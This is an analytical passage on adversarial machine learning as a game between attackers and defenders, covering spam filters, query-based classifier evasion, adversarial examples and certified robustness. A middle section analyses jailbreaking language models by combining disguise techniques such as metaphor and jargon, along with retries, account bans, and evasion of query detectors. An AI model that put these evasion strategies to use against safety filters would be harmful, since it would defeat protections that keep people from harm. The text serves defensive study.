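All these models assume that the defender knows, at least roughly, what attacks cost and earn, which can be hard to find out. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of altering messages, ρ_S, by checking which value worked best on recent mail. But changing ρ_S barely affected performance on that mail, even though it affected performance on later mail, so they had to choose a value without good evidence.

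A defender who is unsure of the payoffs can assume the most favourable plausible ones, assume the least favourable ones, or assign each possibility a probability. Suppose the provider in the first example knows that a blocked message costs a spammer 0.25 but doesn't know whether a delivered one earns him 1 or 2.25. To deter spammers, the provider has to block slightly more than 80% of mail if a delivered message earns 1, and slightly more than 90% if it earns 2.25.

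| Provider's loss (approximate) | Delivery earns spammers 1 | Delivery earns spammers 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks just over 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Blocks just over 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An optimistic provider assumes the lower earnings and blocks 80%, so it loses 0.8 if it is right and 1.6 if it is wrong. A pessimistic provider blocks 90% and loses 0.9 either way. A Bayesian provider that gives the higher earnings a probability q expects to lose 0.8 + 0.8q if it blocks 80%, so it chooses 80% when q is below 1/8 and 90% when q is above it. The same calculation applies if both kinds of spammer exist and q is the share with higher earnings. If that share is 5%, the provider does best to block 80%, deterring most spammers and tolerating the rest.

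The optimistic choice is hard to justify here, because being wrong costs eight times as much as the extra false alarms. It could be the better choice if blocking legitimate mail were more expensive, or if the higher earnings were very unlikely.

Optimism and pessimism can also refer to assumptions about how an attacker breaks ties when the defender knows his payoffs. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is optimistic in this sense. Hardt and colleagues are partly optimistic, since they assume that a person who is indifferent between changing and staying put will not change. Brückner and Scheffer are formally pessimistic, but the assumption has no effect in the cases they solve, because all the senders' best responses are equivalent for the filter. Ties usually matter less than unknown payoffs. In the spam example, a provider can guard against a tie by blocking 81% of mail instead of 80%, but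 it has to block 90% to guard against the spammer having higher earnings.

Treating the game as zero-sum is more pessimistic still, because it assumes the spammer only wants to harm the provider. Such a spammer would send spam whatever it cost him, and the provider's best commitment would be to block all mail, at a loss of 1. If the spammers actually wanted to make money, the provider could have deterred them at a loss of 0.8.

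*Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with the paper by Dalvi and colleagues, takes the Bayesian approach, known as adversarial risk analysis. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible payoffs and beliefs, uses them to work out how likely each attack is, and chooses the classifier with the best expected result. Unlike the usual equilibrium models, this approach doesn't require the attacker to know the defender's payoffs. But the defender needs a source for her probabilities, and the experience of Brückner and colleagues suggests that past mail may not provide them.

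## What favours the attacker apart from the order of moves?

An attacker often needs only one gap, so the defender has to close them all. The attacker may also be able to retry without penalty and learn from each failure. These advantages don't depend on moving second, and the defender can sometimes remove them. Having many possible attacks helps little against a defence that stops most of them at once, and retries are less useful if the attacker may lose an account with each failure.

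### One gap is enough

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) illustrates the problem with two people searching the same software for bugs. In its example, a program the size of Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year. Brian, who defends the computer, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

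Brian finds about 10,000 bugs a year, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times what its assumptions imply.) Brian already does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, but he would need nearly 700 million hours of testing to have an even chance of finding that bug within the year.

Moving second wouldn't help Brian unless he could see which bug Paddy had found. Paddy finds bugs at random, so Brian learns nothing useful from knowing Paddy's method.

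Anderson considers several factors that could reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, but together they still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing. A more promising option is to remove many bugs with a single fix. For example, a new compiler might eliminate every stack overflow, a common type of memory error.

Developers can also make the security-critical part of the program small enough to check thoroughly. Suppose this part has only 100 bugs, and testers who concentrate on it find each one 10,000 times as fast. Paddy still finds about one bug a year, but Brian now has 100 times the hours he needs on average to find any particular bug, so he almost certainly finds them all. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept this design because it would make applications harder to develop. More testing of the whole program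 is not an easy substitute either. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument that testing large systems quickly brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

### Weakest-link contests

Economists call this a weakest-link contest, because the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to break through on only one. Suppose both sides value overall victory at 1, and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. If both keep spending until another unit would gain them only as much as it costs, the results are as follows.

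| Number of fronts | Total spending by each side | Chance that the defender holds every front | Defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.125 | −0.06 |

With three fronts, the defender would do better to spend nothing, so the last row can't be an equilibrium. But if the defender always spent nothing, the attacker would spend almost nothing, and defending would be worthwhile again. The defender therefore has to randomise. Derek Clark and Kai Konrad analysed such contests in 2007 and found that a defender with enough fronts sometimes spends nothing.

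The weakest point may also belong to someone who has little reason to protect it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging network operators for attacks that come from their networks.

Anderson supports the claim that liability matters with a survey of cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, so some of the attackers' success in the other countries was due to poor incentives rather than unavoidable difficulty of defence.

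Incentives can also stop people from reporting the flaws they find. Anderson imagines an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

### Combining techniques against a language model

Filters for language models have a similar problem when an attacker can disguise the same request in many ways. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who hides a harmful aim behind one or more techniques, such as metaphor, poetry or technical jargon.

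The attacker has aim i with probability p(i) and chooses among N combinations of techniques. The defender divides a budget c among all the pairs of an aim and a combination. One unit is enough to block a pair every time, and half a unit blocks it half the time. The attacker then uses the least protected combination for his aim. If protection against one combination does nothing against the others, and c is no greater than N, the defender's loss in equilibrium is

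1 − (c/N) · max_i p(i).

The defender should spread her effort evenly over the combinations for any aim she protects against, because the attacker would exploit any weak point. Each unit of effort on aim i then reduces her loss by p(i)/N, so she puts all her effort into the most likely aim.

Suppose the defender has a budget of 10, and the attacker has five equally likely aims and can use any one of 20 techniques. The defender can block half the attempts for one aim and none for the others, so her loss is 0.90. If the attacker combines three techniques at a time, he has 1,140 combinations, and her loss rises to 0.998.

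The attacker doesn't need to move second to achieve this. If he had to commit first, he could pick one of the combinations uniformly at random, and the defender could do no better than before, so the duality gap is zero. The loss is high because the defender has too much to cover.

Wu and colleagues conclude that in this basic game the defender will fail completely as the attacker combines more techniques. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that protection doesn't carry over between combinations. If it carried over fully, one unit would block every disguise for a given aim, so the defender could block all five aims with five units. Her loss would then be 0, with half her budget unused.

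Partial transfer of protection also makes a large difference. Suppose each unit spent on one combination gives a fixed fraction of its protection to every other combination.

| Protection that carries over | Loss with 20 combinations | Loss with 1,140 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

With 10% transfer, the loss never exceeds 0.80, however many combinations there are.

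In a more realistic version of the game, Wu and colleagues limit the total protection that each combination can receive from effort spent on all combinations. They intend this to rule out "defend once, cover everything" outcomes, but it doesn't. A single measure could protect every combination, and the total for each would stay low if nothing else protected it. A filter that checks the model's answer for dangerous content might come close to this if it worked however the attacker phrased the request.

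Some disguises also affect the answer. A request phrased as a metaphor may get a metaphorical reply, which is harder to filter but less useful. Wu and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which usefulness falls towards zero as the attacker adds techniques, and show that there is then a best number to combine. If each technique made the answer 5% less useful in the example above, and the defender knew how many to expect, the attacker would do best to combine two, for a payoff of 0.893, compared with 0.855 for one and 0.856 for three.

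Their experiments suggest that having more techniques helps the attacker, but less than the formula without transfer implies. Against GPT-3.5 with a filter, the share of attempts that produced a helpful answer was 0.20 when the attacker could choose from two techniques, 0.45 with ten, and 0.50 when the attacker combined the ten in pairs. With the budget set so that the formula gives 0.20 for two techniques, it predicts 0.84 for ten and 0.96 for the 45 possible pairs. The difference could arise because protection against one technique carries over to others, but also because the answers were less useful or the attacker failed to find the weakest points.

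### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues propose that the defender trick the attacker into using a combination she has prepared for. She could accept some malicious requests but return harmless, uninformative answers, so that a well-protected combination looks like a weak point. With one such trap for each of the five aims, she could use five units to block every attack, and her loss would fall from 0.998 to 0.

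Traps work only if the attacker believes what he sees. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, he knows that the defender sets them, so he can avoid combinations that look unusually weak. If she has spent her whole budget on traps, nothing protects the other combinations and her loss is 1. He can also ignore the apparent weak points and choose a combination at random, which guarantees him 0.998 if protection doesn't carry over. Traps therefore can't lower the value of the game.

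The defender could keep the locations of the traps secret and change them regularly, which the principle allows. But even a secret trap at one of 1,140 combinations is unlikely to catch an attacker who chooses at random.

Fabricated answers could still help against an attacker who knows about them. If he can't tell a real answer from a false one, each apparent success is worth less to him. But an honest user whose request looked suspicious might also receive a false answer.

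To test the defence, Wu and colleagues forced their attacker to use the combinations that the target handled best. The share of attempts that produced a helpful answer fell by between 40% and 71% across four models. This measures how much an attacker would lose if the defence fooled them, but not how often it would do so. The experiment also did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

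### Free retries

Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts may be weak against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The independence assumption matters because an average success rate of 1% could also mean that 1% of requests always get through and the other 99% never do. In that case, 100 attempts at a request would have the same 1% chance of success as one. The defender benefits if the attacker's variants tend to fail for the same reason.

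Bans make failure costly. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 20% chance of a permanent ban, and the attacker continues until he succeeds or loses his account. On any attempt, he has a 1% chance of success and a 0.99 × 20% = 19.8% chance of a ban. His chance of eventual success is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 4.8%.

The filter is no more accurate than before, but the attacker now gets only about five attempts on average.

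If the attacker can open new accounts, 20 of them restore his chance of success to about 63%. He needs about 21 accounts on average to succeed once, which costs about $2 at 10 cents per account and about $100 at $5. The ban then makes his attempts cost money instead of limiting their number, and whether this deters him depends on what a success is worth, as with the spammers in the previous section. A provider can raise the price of an account by asking for a phone number or payment card, though this also puts off some honest users.

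Strict bans also punish honest users for the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one legitimate message in a thousand, and each flag carries the same 20% chance of a ban. Someone who sends 1,000 legitimate messages then has an 18% chance of losing their account. The provider could wait for several flags before banning anyone, but attackers would then get more attempts.

An attacker can avoid bans by practising on a stand-in model and sending only the most promising messages to the real target. Bans therefore work best when success depends on details of the target that the attacker can learn only by querying it.

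### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker can also learn from a failed attempt what to change. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to get a blocked message past a classifier with little change. The attacker starts with one message that the classifier blocks and another that it accepts. He can submit any message, but he learns only whether it passes. His goal is a message that passes and differs from the blocked one by at most 1 + ε times the smallest change that would work.

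Lowd and Meek solved this for linear classifiers by reconstructing the boundary between blocked and accepted messages. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the whole boundary. Its results cover classifiers for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex.

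Suppose the blocked set is convex and the cost of a change is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the 2D messages he can make by changing one of the filter's D features, in either direction, by an amount that costs C. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block every other change that costs C, because each of those is a weighted average of the single-feature changes. The attacker then needs a change that costs more than C. If one of the messages passes, C is enough, and he tries a lower cost.

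Each round narrows the range of possible costs. If the cheapest successful change costs between C⁺ and C⁻, the number of rounds is

L = log₂ [ log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ],

rounded up. Suppose the range is from 1 to 1,024 and the attacker wants to be within 10% of the cheapest change. He needs seven rounds. With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries, so he needs no more than 14,000. An improved version of the method takes on the order of L + √L · D queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least D or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger, which here means at least 1,000.

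Some filters are much harder to evade in this way. If only the accepted set is convex, the method of Nelson and colleagues takes on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, that is a thousand trillion queries, more than any spammer could send. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance, the number of queries may grow exponentially with the number of features. But these figures apply to finding a nearly optimal message, and an attacker who will accept any message that passes may need far fewer queries.

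### Hidden scores, rate limits and query detectors

Hiding the filter's scores slows these attacks but doesn't prevent them, because they use only yes-or-no answers. If a linear filter showed its exact score for each message, an attacker could change one feature at a time and work out its weight from the change in score. With 1,000 features, he would know the entire filter after 1,001 queries. Without scores, he can still skip half the directions because the filter is linear, so in the example above he needs at most 7,000 queries to find a nearly optimal message, about seven times as many as with scores.

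A rate limit can delay the attacker further. If each account can send 50 messages a day, 7,000 queries take 140 days with one account but less than two days with 100. The delay matters most if the provider updates the filter during it, because earlier answers may no longer apply. Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter stays the same throughout the attack.

The pattern of queries may also reveal the attacker. In the search described above, every test message differs from the same advertisement in only one feature. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, but they ignore secrecy in order to study the best possible attack. Real attackers have to avoid detection. The practical attack that Wu and colleagues tested began with 5,000 prompts, five for each pairing of ten techniques and 100 harmful aims, and a watchful provider might well notice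 them.

Some detectors look for this behaviour by storing recent inputs and rejecting new ones that are too similar. They initially did well against standard query attacks on image classifiers. In 2023, however, Ryan Feng and colleagues used a detector's rejections of early queries to work out how it judged similarity, then designed later queries to avoid triggering it. On several datasets, this raised the success rate of attacks against recent detectors from almost zero to almost 100%. A detector that quietly recorded suspicious queries and banned the account later would reveal less, but cheap new accounts would weaken that defence.

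### What happens when both sides invest more

Anderson concluded that attack is simply easier than defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that which is easier can depend on how much both sides invest. They describe a conflict by a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect if he invests A and the defender invests D, and examine how that success changes as both investments grow in the same proportion.

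In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the defender still leaves many gaps to exploit. Once investment is high enough for the defender to cover nearly everything, further increases help the defender. Their example is a border wall, which is much more than twice as effective along the whole border as along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall. They suggest that France might have fared better in the Second World War if it and Germany had both had twice the resources, because France could have extended the fortifications of the Maginot Line.

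In a smaller version of Anderson's example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender spend equal time looking for them. The defender fixes every flaw she finds, and the attacker succeeds if he finds one she missed.

| Time each side spends, as a multiple of the average time to find a particular flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 63% |
| 0.7 | Nearly 100% |
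| 5 | 49% |
| 8 | 3% |

Brian's 10 million hours are only 1% of the average time it takes to find a particular bug, so he is far from the point where more investment by both sides would favour him.

The defender reaches that point only if the supply of flaws is limited and the ones she fixes stay fixed. If each software update adds new flaws, or an attacker invents new disguises faster than she learns to recognise them, she may never reach it. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect the pattern in every kind of conflict. They think it may apply to defence against drone swarms, for example, but probably not to missile defence.

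They expect progress in AI to have much the same effect as more investment, because it will increase the number of software flaws that each side can find. In the example above, AI that made both sides ten times as fast would raise the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 63% if both sides started at the top of the table. If both had already spent five times the average time needed to find a particular flaw, it would reduce the attacker's chance from 49% to almost zero.

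## How much error can no classifier avoid?

Even a defender who plays optimally loses if the value of the game is high. For a classifier, this happens when the attacker can make inputs from different classes identical, because no rule can then label them all correctly. Several theorems show that nearly every input is vulnerable to attack in certain high-dimensional spaces. On standard image data with the usual attack budgets, however, the best available estimate of the unavoidable error is zero, and trained networks have far higher error.

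### Concentration of measure

The squared coordinates of a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, this is about 0.58, and many points are far from the equator. With 1,001 dimensions it is about 0.03, and more than 99% of points are within 0.1 of the equator. Almost every point in the northern hemisphere is therefore close to the southern one. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

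Among regions that cover at least half of a sphere, a hemisphere is the best case for a defender because it expands the least when every point within a distance ε is added. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this fact to classifiers. Any classifier with two or more classes assigns at least one of them to no more than half the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point is within ε of one of them.

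Let V be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A random input from the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Suppose the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, so V is 2, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1. Two random points are usually about 1.4 apart, so 0.1 is a small change.

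| Dimensions | Inputs that are misclassified or can be given another label |
|---|---|
| 101 | At least 24% |
| 501 | At least 89% |
| 1,001 | At least 99% |
| 2,001 | At least 99.99% |

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a similar result for every space with this property. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, half of all inputs are within a small change of one of those mistakes, and nearly all are within a slightly larger change. For example, suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent coin tosses, and the classifier is wrong only on the 1% of inputs with the most heads. Those inputs have more than 5,116 heads, while a typical input has about 5,000, so changing about 117 tosses, or 1.2% of the input, is enough to cause an error.

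Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when they searched the inner sphere for errors, they found them on average only 0.18 away from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

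They also proved that if a model is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double this distance, the model would have to reduce its error rate to below two in a million.

### What the theorems assume

The results of Gilmer and Mahloujifar don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers can exist. Gilmer and colleagues produced one for the two-sphere problem by training a simpler network, whose form suited the problem, on 50 million points, and it had no adversarial examples.

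Shafahi's theorem also covers perfect classifiers, but only because it defines a successful attack differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes the two definitions: Mahloujifar's attacker has to reach a point that the classifier gets wrong, while Shafahi's only has to reach a point that the classifier labels differently from the original. Suppose the true classes are the two hemispheres of a sphere. Moving a point across the equator changes the label a perfect classifier gives it, but the new label is correct because the point's true class has changed too. If the attacker's budget is too small to change any point's true class, the classes can't fill the sphere as these hemispheres do.

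The theorem also requires each class to be widely spread. With 1,001 dimensions and a step of 0.1, the bound falls to zero once V reaches about 237, which happens if the class occupies less than about 0.4% of the sphere. Photographs probably occupy a far smaller share of the space of possible images, most of which look like static.

Having more pixels doesn't in itself make an image easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues show this by enlarging MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles each image's length as a vector, and doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with nearly the same number of dimensions. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs,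 which are less tightly concentrated in the space of images.

The way the budget is measured matters as well. For images whose values run from 0 to 1, Shafahi and colleagues derive the bound

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class and is never less than 1. This bound applies both when ε limits the total length of the change and when it limits the change to each value. In the second case, a common budget is 8/255, for which the formula gives −4 or less. A probability is never negative, so the bound provides no information. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of change.

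The bound of Gilmer and colleagues doesn't explain the weakness of real digit classifiers either. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST, the nearest error was 1.3 away on average. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 away on average, about five times as far. So the geometry of the data allows much more robust classifiers with about the same error rate.

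In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a more direct way to estimate the upper limit on the robustness of any model with a given error rate, by measuring how concentrated a particular dataset is. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the method.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that the inevitability theorems may be too general for natural data, since people are quite robust at visual tasks. A person who recognises a cat usually still recognises it after a barely visible change to the picture. This is good evidence that some robust classifier exists. It isn't proof, because nobody can calculate the worst small change for a human brain as they can for a network.

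### Matching one class with the other

For two classes, the minimum adversarial risk has an exact formula. Suppose the classes are equally common. Let M be the largest share of one class that can be matched with points of the other class no more than 2ε away, using each point only once. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that

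minimum adversarial risk = M / 2,

provided the defender may use any classifier. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, moving a point costs nothing if the distance is at most 2ε and 1 if it is more.

The risk can't be lower, because the attacker can move both points of a matched pair to their midpoint, where any classifier is wrong about one of the two.

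The defender can also achieve this minimum. Suppose there are 100 images in each class and the attacker can form at most ten pairs that share no images. A standard theorem about matchings then guarantees that some set of ten images includes at least one from every pair the attacker could form. If the defender accepts errors on those ten, it can classify the other 190 correctly under any permitted attack, so the risk is 5%.

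The attacker can use the same midpoints against any classifier, and the defender needs only a fixed classifier, so this minimum error is the value of the game and the duality gap is zero. In the three-point example, every input has a match, and the formula gives the same minimum of 1/2 as before.

The formula also works for continuous data. Suppose the two classes follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the lowest possible error is 2.3%. It rises to 15.9% if the attacker can move each input by 1, and to 50% if the attacker can move each input by 2, which is enough to make the two curves identical.

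With more than two classes, counting pairs is not enough, as the triangle of three inputs showed. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) handles these cases with a linear program that accounts for conflicts among three or more inputs.

### The minimum on real images

If no two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, nothing can be matched and the minimum risk is zero. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this condition holds for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

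| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The figure for SVHN excludes three duplicate or very noisy images out of about 73,000, and Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar exceptions. On the remaining images, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class would withstand every permitted attack, because an image moved by ε is still closer to its own class than to any other.

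This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a dataset is only a sample. If you labelled 2,000 pictures of static by tossing a coin for each, the measured minimum risk would be zero, because any two of them would be far apart in thousands of dimensions. Yet nobody could predict the labels of new pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. The evidence from human vision doesn't have this weakness, since people can recognise images they have never seen.

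Pydi and Jog also calculated the minimum error for several image datasets and for versions enlarged with altered copies of the images. Some of the values were above zero. But Yang and colleagues report that the transport estimates for standard datasets are zero at typical budgets.

The minimum error rises with the attacker's budget. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and limited the total length of the change to an image rather than the change to each pixel value. Adversarially trained networks had a higher error than this minimum on the same images, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training failed completely at a budget of about 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classes were further apart and an attacker would have needed a much larger budget there to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

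### Why trained classifiers fall short

The adversarially trained network that Pinot and colleagues tested misclassified 58% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The measured minimum error at this budget is zero, so much of the network's error probably comes from something other than overlap between the classes.

One possible cause is a shortage of data. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an ordinary one. In their model, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions, and the number of examples needed for d features and a budget β is roughly proportional to β²d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

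For example, suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each averages 0.2 or −0.2 in one class and the opposite in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A simple classifier weights each feature by its average in the training examples, after reversing the signs of the examples from one class. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel out when the classifier adds up the features, and it misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000. If an attacker changes every feature by 0.1 in the most harmful direction, the errors no longer cancel out, and the classifier misclassifies nearly every input. With ten training examples, the weights are accurate enough that the same attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of inputs.

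The two-sphere experiment shows the same effect. The simple network became perfect with 50 million training points. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on only one million, it had errors near many inputs, although they found none in 20 million random tests.

Robustness may also conflict with ordinary accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which one feature predicts the class reliably but imperfectly, and many others each predict it weakly. Suppose the strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 1.

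| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy when the attacker can change each feature by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

An attacker with this budget can reverse the average of every weak feature but can't flip the strong one. A defender who wants robustness therefore has to give up nearly five percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

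Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap, whereas those in the image datasets are separated. When classes are far enough apart, one classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. They found that three robust training methods performed much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy with and without attacks. At least some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore came from the training methods. Some real conflict may remain, because they measured the separation on samples.

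A robust classifier may also exist but be too hard to find. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that, for some tasks, no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn one. This model covers a broad type of algorithm that learns from estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, the same work shows that if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples contain enough information to identify it. In such cases, collecting more data may not help a defender who lacks the computing power to use it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the result as applying to particular scenarios, and the result does not show that image recognition is one of them.

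Computational difficulty can hinder attackers too. Finding the nearest input that a neural network misclassifies is NP-hard in general, and Shafahi and colleagues note that computational hardness could prevent attacks in practice even where adversarial examples exist.

### What a defender can guarantee

Certified robustness limits attackers, whereas the results above limit defenders. It proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular answer. The most widely applicable method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a precise guarantee in 2019.

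The defender makes many copies of an input x and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. She runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the second most common.

An attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst case for the defender is a network that gives the leading answer only on one side of a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction of the attack, so that the cloud moves straight towards the other side. In that direction, the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x for the leading answer to have probability p_A. After the attack it is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r ahead. The probability of the leading answer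 is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of the runner-up is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The leading answer stays ahead as long as r is less than

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The defender can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so she estimates them from samples and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A and upper limit for p_B (*Position*, 2025). The certificate is therefore correct only with high probability. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Within the certified radius, knowing the network doesn't help the attacker. Retrying barely helps, because it works only if the defender draws an unlucky sample.

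The certified radius limits the total length of the change, so when an attacker changes many pixels, the guarantee covers only small changes to each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a total length of 0.64 allows each to change by only about 3/255 if all change equally. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, well outside the certified radius.

More noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* therefore chooses the noise level separately for each input. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead uses an image-generating model to remove much of the noise before classification. Its approximate certified accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images the classifier both labels correctly and certifies) was as follows.

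| Certified radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% |

The remaining images may still withstand attacks, since failing to certify an answer doesn't show that an attacker can change it. But the guarantee covers only changes that are small by the standards of ordinary attacks. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 1.5 allows each to change by just under 1/255.

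*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of the changes to all values. Its certified accuracy was 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. However, it calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network near each input. Unless the certificate accounts for the error in that approximation, the guarantee applies to the approximation rather than the network, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

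### Cryptographic limits on filters

We can learn little about language models from distances between images, because an attacker can rewrite a whole request. Some recent theorems instead assume limits on what either side can compute.

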